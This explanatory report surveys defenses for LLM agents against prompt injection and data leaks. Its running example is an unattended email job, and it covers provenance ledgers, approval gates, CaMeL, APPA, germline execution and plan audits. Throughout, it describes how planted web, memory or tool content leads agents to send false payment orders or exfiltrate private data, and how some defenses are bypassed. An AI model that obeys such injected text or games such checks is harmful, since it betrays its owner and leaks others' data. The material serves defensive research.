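The program applies Denning's rule to the agent's stored material. For each session, it also keeps a transcript provenance set, which lists every item whose content has appeared in the model's context. Anything the model writes inherits the origins of the whole set, so the model cannot remove a stranger's tag by rewording a note. If the program condenses the transcript, the summary inherits those origins too.

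A gate outside the model checks any action that affects the outside world, lasts beyond the session or changes something that another party will read. It allows the action if the owner trusts all of its recorded origins. Otherwise, the action needs the owner's approval for that exact action, which the program identifies by a digest:

$$\delta = H(\text{kind}, \text{contributing items}, \text{arguments}, \text{target}, \text{owner's device})$$

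$H$ is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest. Each approval works only once, and it can't authorize a different email because the digest changes if the recipient, the message or the set of contributing items changes.

In the OpenClaw attack, the memory note about the "health-check" would keep the tag of the person who emailed it. When the owner later asked for the job, the origins of the `cron` call would include that tag, so the gate would refuse the call even though the owner requested it.

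Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate allows an action only if its recorded origins are all trusted or the owner has freshly approved that exact action. The proof depends on seven assumptions:

1. Every read or write of tracked material passes through one of ten checkpoints in the program.
2. The program takes each source tag from an authenticated source, and the model cannot edit it.
3. The program can list every item that contributed to an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
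4. Approvals arrive only through a separate channel, secured by hardware, that the model cannot write to.
5. The program verifies that each approval is genuine, using a signature or something equally hard to forge.
6. The program keeps a permanent record of used approvals, so nobody can use one twice.
7. Two different actions will not in practice produce the same digest, and the same action always produces the same one.

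The first and third are hard to guarantee in an agent that can run shell commands or install other people's code. The paper therefore says the agent must run inside a sandbox, to stop code that acts without passing a checkpoint.

Maloyan and Namiot wrote the gate's decision procedure and connected five of the ten checkpoints, using imitations of two OpenClaw functions. Their software passes 42 tests, but 13 confirm only that the OpenClaw code cited in the paper hasn't moved. The five working checkpoints cover incoming messages, memory writes, memory retrieval, tool calls and scheduled jobs. The missing ones cover installing skills, loading them, running shell commands, writing files, and sending messages or network requests. The prototype therefore lacks the check that the morning email needs, although the design includes it. Nobody has deployed the defense or tested it against an attacker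 who adapts to it.

The table applies each system's published rules to two harms in the morning job. These are deductions from the rules, not test results.

| System | How long the record lasts | False payment order to the colleague | Private mail to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnigent's policy | One session | Allowed | Blocked |
| SAMOS | One connection to the gateway | Allowed | Blocked at the mailbox search |
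| Microsoft's Teams policy, applied to email | The agent's context | Allowed | Held for a person |
| Provenance binding with its published tool list | One context, plus any it messages through the layer | Allowed | Allowed |
| GAAP | Across tasks | Allowed once the manager permits page text to go to the colleague | Held until the manager decides |
| Maloyan and Namiot's full design | Across tasks, memory and files | Held | Held |

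Only Maloyan and Namiot's design holds back the false payment order, because it holds back every email the agent tries to send after reading an untrusted page. The other systems that track untrusted text could do the same with a stricter policy. GAAP could not, because it doesn't record whether a source is trusted.

### Testing the process boundary

The manager's agent program could keep one ledger in memory and share it among all the tools in its process. That would be enough to connect the web page to the email during one uninterrupted run, but it could fail if the program restarts, delegates work, saves notes or creates a job that runs elsewhere.

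Suppose the agent reads the supplier's page, and the program saves the conversation. The computer then restarts before the email goes out, and the program reloads the conversation. The page is back in the model's context, but the ledger is empty. To prevent this, the program must save the ledger with the conversation. If it finds a conversation without a ledger, it should assume that both labels apply. Maloyan and Namiot's gate similarly treats any item without a tag as untrusted.

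A sub-agent in another process creates a different gap. The main agent might ask it to read the page and return a summary, so that `fetch_page` never runs in the main process. Let $L_p$ be the main agent's ledger and $L_c$ the sub-agent's. The sub-agent should start with the labels of whatever it receives, and its reply should bring its own labels back:

$$L_p \leftarrow L_p \cup L_c$$

Omnigent advises treating instructions from another agent as untrusted, which protects the sub-agent. The main agent needs the same protection when it reads the sub-agent's reply. If the programs can't exchange ledgers, the main agent can safely treat every reply as both untrusted and private, but this will hold more email.

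Saved notes need labels of their own. If Tuesday's session starts with an empty ledger, a false preference planted by Monday's page looks like something the manager chose. When session $s$ creates an item $x$, and a later session $s'$ reads it, the program should apply

$$L_x \leftarrow L_s \qquad \text{and then} \qquad L_{s'} \leftarrow L_{s'} \cup L_x$$

GAAP's log does part of this. If the agent writes a Social Security number to a file, a later task that reads the file gets the right label. But the log would not show that a stranger had influenced the false preference. For tools that don't supply labels, Microsoft suggests treating results as untrusted by default if the tool reaches the outside world, and as private if it requires a login. A tool that reads a local notes file might meet neither condition, so the file's contents could lose both labels between tasks.

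The same problem can arise between sessions on one computer. Maloyan and Namiot sketch a case in which a member of a group chat persuades the agent to create a skill. OpenClaw runs the group session in a sandbox. But if the owner has given that session write access to the shared workspace, the new skill appears in the folder from which the owner's main session loads skills. A ledger inside the sandbox would affect the main session only if the ledger's labels were attached to the skill file.

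Labels on stored items still can't cover information conveyed by an item's absence. If a job saves a file only when the supplier's prices rise, a missing file shows that they didn't rise, but there is no item to label. GAAP handles such choices within a single plan by labeling everything that depends on a branch, but its log has no entry for a file the agent never wrote. Maloyan and Namiot's proof has the same limit because it concerns recorded origins, and the transcript provenance set contains only items that appeared in the context.

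Finally, a scheduled job may run without the agent. The `cron` entry in the OpenClaw attack can send its results directly to the attacker's web address. In another of Maloyan and Namiot's sketches, the owner asks the agent to follow an online guide to setting up a command shell. The agent copies a malicious line from the guide into a startup file, and the line runs whenever the owner opens a shell. Because the agent isn't involved at that point, the check has to happen when the agent writes the file. The prototype covers jobs created through OpenClaw's scheduling tool, but not those created by a shell command or by writing a file.

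The table compares three ways to keep the record in these situations.

| Situation | Ledger in the process's memory | Ledger saved with each session | Labels also saved with data and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program restarts and resumes a session | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| A sub-agent elsewhere reads the page | Missed | Missed | Kept |
| The agent reads Monday's note on Tuesday | Kept only if the process is still running | Missed | Kept |
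| The agent creates a job that runs outside it | Missed when the job runs | Missed when the job runs | Missed when the job runs, so the program must check its creation |

### When one job's reading marks another's

A process-wide ledger can also connect unrelated jobs. Suppose the manager's agent program also sends a weekly staff rota based on an internal calendar. If the morning job and the rota job share a ledger, reading the supplier's page marks both. Under the two-condition policy, the program then holds the rota, even though no outsider could have influenced it.

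This problem gets worse as the number of jobs grows. If each of ten earlier jobs had an independent 20% chance of reading something untrusted (both figures are invented), a clean job would have about an 89% chance of inheriting the mark. A process that runs for weeks will probably hold nearly every email for approval. Its owner may then start approving emails without reading them, or restart the program to clear the record.

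Giving each session its own ledger avoids this, provided that the sessions have separate contexts and pass labels along with anything they exchange. The problem can return if every job adds to one notes file with a single set of labels, because the labels from one job's reading soon apply to every job. Labels on individual notes would limit the spread, but only if each job loads just the notes it needs.

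Finer tracking seems to work in at least some settings. GAAP tracks individual values through a plan, and Stanley and colleagues report that excessive labeling caused no failures in their own 20 tasks. Such precision isn't possible when a model reads everything in one context. GAAP has the same limit when it returns a result to the model for further planning, and then applies that result's labels to every call in the next plan.

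A long-running mail or document tool can also link sessions that look separate, because it may retain data from one session while handling another. The agent's ledgers can record calls to the tool but not what it retains between them.

### Wrong labels from honest tools

An honest person could easily mislabel a tool that reads a mailbox. `search_mail` returns private messages, some written by strangers, so its output is both private and untrusted. Omnigent's example assigns each tool to one role, and a manager who followed that pattern would probably classify `search_mail` as private only. An attacker could then send an email instructing the agent to find other messages and forward them. The policy would allow this because the session would be marked private but not untrusted.

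Labels based on location have a similar weakness. The version of GitHub's server for Microsoft's scheme labels everything from a private repository as trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's message into an issue there, the customer's words would count as trusted. An accurate label would have to follow the message from where the employee found it.

A wrong annotation in GAAP can have lasting effects. If someone wrongly states that an airline never returns passport numbers, GAAP stops attaching the passport-number label to the airline's replies. Stanley and colleagues propose public, community-reviewed annotations, which should help with popular services but may do little for a company's in-house tool.

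When a label is missing, the program can assume the worst, as GAAP does for services without annotations. The manager would then get extra holds until someone described the tool properly, but extra holds are easier to notice than a leak. Assuming the worst doesn't help when a label is present but wrong.

### Dishonest tools

A tool with accurate labels can also leak data through code its users don't know about. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) studied tools with valid signatures from their publishers. A signature proves who published the code but not what the code does.

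In the main example, a document tool sends files to an online image-to-text service that is allowed to see invoices but not salary records. An agent first uses the tool on a salary sheet in a way that keeps the data local, but hidden code saves a copy. When the agent later converts an invoice, the tool adds the salary data to the request. The agent has made an ordinary call with an invoice, and the tool has contacted a permitted service.

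An exposure ledger could miss this completely. It checks the call before the tool runs, and it might reasonably allow an invoice to go to the conversion service. The tool adds the salary data to the request afterward. A ledger would do better if the tool hid the salary data in its reply and relied on the agent to send it on. The ledger would still contain *private* if the agent had read the salary sheet earlier in the same session, but a new session's ledger might contain nothing if the agent had read it the day before.

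Many systems label a tool's reply according to the tool and the current call, which assumes that the tool has no hidden memory. Aun and colleagues tested this assumption in CaMeL, a system that runs a model's plan and tracks where the data came from. A tool received a private email in one call and returned its text in a later one. CaMeL labeled the later reply public and allowed it to go to an untrusted recipient, although it refused to send the original email directly. The test worked only if someone had declared that the tool had no side effects. The researchers did not test FIDES because they had no code for it.

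They also ran 51 attacks three times each under increasingly strict protection. Each row below keeps the protections in the rows above it. For the labels, the researchers used their own version of the approach in FIDES and CaMeL.

| Protection | Runs that leaked data, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | 114 (74.5%) |
| Labels on each tool reply | 108 (70.6%) |
| Limits on files and network destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
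| A new tool process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |

Restarting the tool for every call clears its memory but doesn't separate two files in the same call. If the agent gives the tool both an invoice and a salary sheet, hidden code can still put the salary data in the invoice request.

The researchers' defense, germline execution, addresses both problems. It keeps a clean copy of the tool that never receives user data, and makes disposable copies from it for each call. Each disposable copy receives only the data that its destination is allowed to receive, and a trusted program delivers requests only from the appropriate copy. A tool that needs to keep data must store it outside the copies, with a label. None of the 153 runs leaked detectable data under this defense, and calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

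The same team wrote the attacks and the defense, and searched for planted strings in what the tools sent. They also prove that the defense limits what each destination can learn, whatever code the tool contains. The proof assumes correct labels and effective isolation, and doesn't cover information conveyed by timing. A tool on someone else's server can't be copied in this way, so the system has to assume that the tool's replies may contain anything the tool was allowed to receive.

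Germline execution is also not designed to stop harmful commands sent to permitted destinations. If a dishonest `fetch_page` added a false payment order to the supplier's text, the order could still reach the colleague, since nothing in it is secret. If a ledger marked every result from `fetch_page` as untrusted, the two-condition policy would hold that email, whether the supplier or the tool's publisher wrote the order.

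## How can a flagged job still do its work?

The manager set up the morning job to read a page that strangers can write to and then send an email, so under the two-condition policy the program holds the summary every day, whether or not anyone has tampered with the page. If she switches the policy off to get her summaries back, a false payment order can go out too. She could instead redesign the job so that the page has less influence over the email, or so that someone checks the email before it goes out.

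The table shows what five redesigns would do in the four runs, assuming that `fetch_page` accepts only the supplier's address. The Run 2 entries cover the false payment order sent to the colleague, which narrower permissions could not stop. The entries follow from the designs and are not test results.

| Redesign | Run 1: ordinary summary | Run 2: false payment order | Run 3: private mail to a stranger | Run 4: accidental leak |
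|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipient and wording | Reduced to a notice | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Typed values from a model without tools | Reduced to figures | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Reading in a child branch | Reduced to figures | Stopped | Stopped | Held if the note has a label |
| Draft for approval | Waits for the manager | Depends on her noticing | Depends on her noticing | Depends on her noticing |
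| Audit against a plan | Sent in full | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |

### Why labels accumulate

A ledger can only grow, so the longer a session lasts, the less the agent may send. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives each session a set of permitted readers, $R$, and a level of trust. The set can only shrink, as in Microsoft's scheme, and the level of trust can only fall, as under the low-water mark policy. With three possible readers and two levels of trust, a session can lose three readers and one level, after which the agent can't send anything to anyone.

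Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that once the label has blocked an email, nothing the agent reads afterward can unblock it. For example, an agent that has read the supplier's page can't regain trust by then reading something reputable.

Much of what such a rule blocks is harmless. In one of the test tasks, an agent checks an employee's personnel file, records the check, and sends a routine announcement to the whole company. The user supplied the announcement's exact wording, which contains nothing from the file. But opening the file removes most of the company from $R$, so the program blocks the announcement if the agent sends it afterward.

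### Fix the recipient and the wording

In the simplest redesign, the page can affect only whether the email is sent. When the manager creates the job, she fixes the colleague's address, as a ScopeGate policy can, and writes the whole message, which is "The supplier's page has changed" followed by a link. An ordinary program compares the page with yesterday's copy and sends the message if they differ. No model reads the page or the saved notes, so nothing from either can enter the email.

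The colleague then has to open the page and look for the new prices, which is most of the work the job was meant to save. The page's author also still controls when notices go out. By changing a comma every night, the author could trigger a notice every morning until the colleague stopped opening them.

If a model does read the page, it still helps to decide as much as possible in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left to outside content. Some requests specified the action and all its details. Others specified the action but left details, such as an amount, to be read from a file. The rest left even the action open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. On GPT-4o mini with no defense, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in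 the other two groups.

The groups contain different tasks, so precision may not explain the whole difference. The morning job belongs in the middle group because the manager chooses the action and the recipient, but the page supplies the message.

### Let a model without tools read the page

The manager could keep the useful figures by leaving blanks for them in the message. Something then has to read the page and fill in the blanks without gaining any control over the mailbox.

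*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes Willison's 2023 proposal to divide this work between two models. The privileged model sees only trusted instructions and chooses the actions. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no access to privileged tools. A hostile page can change what the quarantined model writes, but it can't make that model search the mailbox or send an email.

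Even with this division, the quarantined model could write the false payment order into the summary. The program can block this by accepting only typed values. Suppose it accepts only a price change between −100.0% and 100.0%, to one decimal place, and a delivery time of 1 to 60 days. The page's author can then choose among 2,001 × 60 = 120,060 possible emails, none of which is a payment order. The author can still choose a false figure, and news that fits neither field, such as a two-week closure in August, won't reach the colleague.

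CaMeL, in which Aun and colleagues found a tool reply with the wrong label, turns the two-model pattern into a complete system. Its privileged model writes a short Python program before the agent has read anything. For the morning job, the program might look like this:

```
page = fetch_page(SUPPLIER_PAGE)
news = quarantined_model(page, fields=[price_change, delivery_days])
send_mail(to=COLLEAGUE, body=fill(TEMPLATE, news))
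```

An interpreter then runs the program. It keeps the page and the extracted values in variables that the privileged model never sees, tracks what each value depends on, and can check a security policy before each tool call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting property control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted information can determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. If the program contains a choice, such as emailing only when prices rise, the page can influence which branch runs. But it can't add a mailbox search, because the program has no line for one.

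The drawback of this design is that planning comes before reading. The privileged model needs the format of each tool's results in advance, and it can't add a step when something unexpected turns up. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the unfinished tasks in their tests to this early planning. If the supplier moved its delivery times to a second page, the morning job would miss them until someone changed the program. A daily job suits this design better than most tasks, since the manager can review one program in March and use it until the page changes.

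Two re-tests from 2026 show how CaMeL performs with newer models and stronger attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among specialized agents under one coordinating agent. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and configuration. They set no security policies, so the results cover the choice of actions, not leaks within a valid plan. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

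| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent summarized the records, pasted the summary into a request, and asked a notification agent to "send this summary" to a colleague on Slack. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

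The Multi-CaMeL extension prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The manager would need the same separation if she gave the reading to one agent and the mailbox to another.

On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent also lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

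Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and nine other defenses against an attacker that adapts. A second model rewrote the hostile text over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. On GPT-4o mini, the rewriting raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, from zero to 28.0%. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

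CaMeL's tracking can also miss the implicit flows that Denning described, in which an untrusted condition conveys information by leaving a variable unchanged. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so its interpreter could let some text that depends on the page into an instruction.

### Confine the reading to a branch

CaMeL needs a separate planner and interpreter for the whole task. APPA lets an ordinary agent open a temporary branch for one risky read. In the morning job, it could work as follows:

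1. The main agent starts a child branch and specifies the form of the answer, such as a price change and a delivery time.
2. The child receives a copy of the conversation so far, along with its label.
3. The child fetches the page, which lowers the child's label but not the main agent's.
4. A checking program accepts the answer only if it has the specified form, which can't include free text.
5. The program discards the child's conversation, and the main agent writes the email from the values.

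Like any sub-agent, the child has to start with the label of whatever it receives. Discarding the child doesn't undo actions it has taken, such as sending an email.

The checking program can't check whether an answer is true. A hostile page could make the child report that prices had fallen by 40%, and the colleague might then place a large order. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether to treat values of this form as trusted. If they are untrusted, receiving one lowers the main agent's label, and the program holds the email as before.

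The branch doesn't help when private notes are in the main agent's context. As in Microsoft's scheme, loading the manager's note about the office would block every email to the colleague, including the ordinary summary.

APPA also closes a gap in the simple exposure ledger, which checks only what the agent has read before a call. One tool in the researchers' tests reads a confidential document and emails it in a single step, so the ledger may still be empty when the agent calls the tool. APPA calculates the label the session would have after the read, and checks the recipient against that label before the tool runs.

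Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks about attacks on agents, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios. They compared it with two configurations based on FIDES, the research system behind Microsoft's labels. The table shows one of these, which tracks labels and blocks forbidden calls. In these runs, the agent's instructions encouraged it to take shortcuts and follow directions embedded in content.

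| Benchmark | Model | APPA: tasks completed (%) | APPA: attacks succeeded (%) | FIDES version: tasks completed (%) | FIDES version: attacks succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.0 | 0 | 60.8 | 25.0 |
| AgentThreatBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.2 | 0 | 74.2 | 30.0 |
| AgentThreatBench | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7 | 0 | 64.2 | 30.8 |
| Bench-Corp | GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 0 | 36 | 34 |
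| Bench-Corp | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89 | 0 | 38 | 35 |
| Bench-Corp | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91 | 0 | 45 | 26 |

The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself. The researchers designed Bench-Corp around APPA's mechanisms, and their FIDES policies omitted several rules that Bench-Corp's scenarios require, such as sending a message exactly once.

Their test of APPA with parts removed is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88.0% of Bench-Corp runs. It completed 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the suggestions it gives an agent after a refusal. No attack succeeded against any version, so blocking alone was enough for security in this test. The branches and suggestions let the agent complete more runs.

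### Save a draft for approval

The manager could instead let the agent write any summary and save it as a draft, which is sent only after she approves it. This keeps the full summary and needs no list of permitted values. Google's `gmail.compose` scope permits sending as well as drafting, so the agent program has to block sending without her approval.

Her approval should cover one exact message, as in the defense against sleeper channels. APPA also ties each approval to a single call, with its final recipient and text.

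The manager's approval could catch all the bad emails in the four runs, but only if she notices what is wrong with them. An unfamiliar address is easy to spot. A false payment order is harder to spot because its author can make it look like routine supplier news. She may also miss the remark about the office because she already knows about the possible closure, so reading about it may not surprise her.

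The main worry is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Kravchenko and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of mandatory approval and leave its study to future work. The morning job could cause it, because if one draft in 250 is bad, the manager approves 249 harmless drafts for each one she needs to catch. At 30 seconds each, a year of approvals takes only about two hours, so she has time to read the drafts but may stop paying attention. If she recognizes a fraction $d$ of the bad drafts, approval removes that fraction of the harm, and $d$ may fall over the months.

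The job also has to wait for her approval. If the agent finishes at six, its draft may sit in her mailbox until nine, or for two weeks if she is on holiday. The colleague who places the orders would then work from old prices.

She can reduce both problems by asking for approval only when a message is unusual. The program could send the figures automatically in a fixed template, and save a draft only if the page contains news that doesn't fit the template. If that happened twice a month, she would read two drafts instead of about twenty, and each would give her a reason to look closely. The signal that there is other news would also have to be a typed value, so a hostile page could suppress it or set it every day.

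### Check the calls against a plan

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a system that keeps the ordinary agent loop but checks each call against a plan. Before the agent reads anything, a model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to write an intent graph. The graph specifies the task's goals, the tools allowed for each goal, any argument values the request determines, and the order of the steps. Conventional code then checks every call against this graph, typically in about six millionths of a second.

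In one example, a user asks who else is attending a networking event. The plan includes looking up the calendar and contacts. The event's description contains a hostile instruction to send an email, and the audit blocks the email because the plan doesn't include sending one.

Plans often leave out a lookup that the agent turns out to need, so Shavit exempts local reads, meaning calls that only read the user's own mail, files or other data. The reasoning is that an injected search does no harm unless the agent later writes or sends something. Web requests are not exempt because their addresses can carry data out.

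The tests replayed records of AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o had no defense, to determine which calls the audit would have stopped. The table covers 76 tasks that Shavit had not used during development. An attack counts as successful if the audit would have missed its first harmful call. "Flagged" includes blocked calls and calls the audit sends for review because of their argument values.

| What the audit checks | Attacks succeeded (%) | Ordinary tasks flagged (%) | Ordinary tasks blocked (%) |
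|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7 | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Tools, with local reads exempt | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Tools and values, with local reads exempt | 4.3 | 25.4 | 8.8 |
| Tools, values and order | 2.0 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Tools, values and order, with local reads exempt | 2.0 | 31.6 | 23.2 |
| The same, with web requests also exempt | 5.8 | 26.8 | 17.5 |

Exempting local reads from checks reduced interrupted tasks without letting more attacks through, but exempting web requests let more through. For an unattended job, the share of tasks flagged matters more than the share blocked, because nobody is there to review a flagged call. Checking values as well as tools flagged about a quarter of ordinary tasks.

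AgentDojo's tool filter, a simpler defense in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, did nearly as well. On the same 76 tasks, 6.5% of attacks succeeded against it, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without the filter. These figures come from complete runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the replays, which assume that a blocked agent gives up. In a complete run, the agent might find another way to achieve the attacker's goal or the user's.

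Shavit tried to settle this with live runs on GPT-5.2. The model followed none of the 20 attacks even without a defense, so the audit had nothing to stop. Kravchenko and colleagues got the same result on AgentDojo in 160 undefended runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and left the benchmark out of their evaluation. The audit's security figures therefore describe an older model that follows hostile text more readily.

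In the morning job, the plan would permit reading the supplier's page and emailing the colleague, so an email to a stranger would fail. But unlike the plan for the networking event, this one includes sending mail, and it can't specify in advance what tomorrow's email will say. A false payment order would therefore pass, as would the remark about the office. The exemption for local reads would also let the agent search the mailbox and include what it found in the email to the colleague.

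### Permissions before an unattended run

All five redesigns need a rule for what happens when the program refuses a tool call and nobody is awake. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a job much like the manager's, in which a scheduler starts an agent at a fixed time to write a digest, perhaps of the day's changes to a project. The Agentao program runs the agent and decides whether to allow each tool call, deny it or ask for confirmation.

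Before the run, the operator sets the agent's tools, working folder, and maximum number of turns. The agent must save its digest in a named file and finish with a line giving the file's name and the number of items. An ordinary program reads that line and reports the result to the scheduler. If the line is missing, the agent reaches its turn limit, or a refused call prevents it from finishing, the run ends with an error, and the scheduler can retry it or alert someone.

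This means the agent never has to treat silence as permission. The manager could set up her job the same way, without `search_mail` and with one permitted recipient, and get an alert if the agent tried anything else. Automatic retries would need a limit, since each one gives a hostile page another chance to mislead the agent.

The final line confirms only that the agent produced a file in the right form, so a digest containing a false payment order would pass. If another program then emailed the file, the agent would not need permission to send mail, but that program would have to check the file's *untrusted* label. Jin and colleagues present this as an illustration and report no measurements of security or completed tasks.

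### Who may declare the data safe?

Before a summary can be sent without the manager reading it, someone must decide that part of the page's content can be treated as safe. Security researchers call a decision to release private data "declassification" and a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted "endorsement".

The model that read the page can't decide whether to remove the label. If the page can change what the model writes in an email, it can also change the model's answer about whether the email is safe, so the page's author could get the label removed by including a convincing reason.

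This can happen even when the rule looks like ordinary code. In another example from Jin and colleagues, an agent drafts replies to customers, and the program sends a reply automatically if its confidence value is at least 0.9. But the model supplies that value as an argument to the call, so a hostile customer message could pass the check by getting the model to report 0.95. The threshold would be more useful if the value came from something the message could not influence.

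APPA places the model outside the trusted part of the system and allows three kinds of release, each of which the operator must register in advance:

- **A ruling** permits one exact call. It leaves the session's label unchanged, so the next email needs its own ruling.
- **A sanitizer** is a program that produces a cleaned copy of the data, for example by removing names, and the copy receives a new label.
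- **A cast** assigns a label to data that arrived without one, up to a limit that the operator has set.

A person, a fixed rule or a second model can issue a ruling, and each has a written mandate that limits what it may approve. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls everything the model reads still can't get a refused call through unless some mandate covers it. The protection therefore depends on what the mandates allow. If the manager authorized a second model to approve any email to her colleague, that model could approve the false payment order.

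A second model is safer if the hostile text doesn't reach it. Shavit added such a reviewer, running on GPT-5.2, for calls the audit had flagged. It receives the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but never the tools' results, and any error leaves the flag in place. With tools and values checked and local reads exempt, the reviewer cleared 7 of 28 harmless flagged calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

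The reviewer still sees the arguments of each call, which may include an attacker's words copied by the agent. Shavit did not test attacks written to persuade the reviewer. In the morning job, the most important argument is the body of the email. The reviewer has to read it to tell a price summary from a payment order, but doing so exposes the reviewer to the page's text.

The manager has a better claim to decide, because the email goes out under her name. The supplier can't vouch for the page on her behalf if customers can post reviews there. She can read and approve today's message, or decide in advance that a price change and a delivery time may go to her colleague without further checks. She could also declare the whole page trusted, which would end the daily holds, but that would also cover any text added later.
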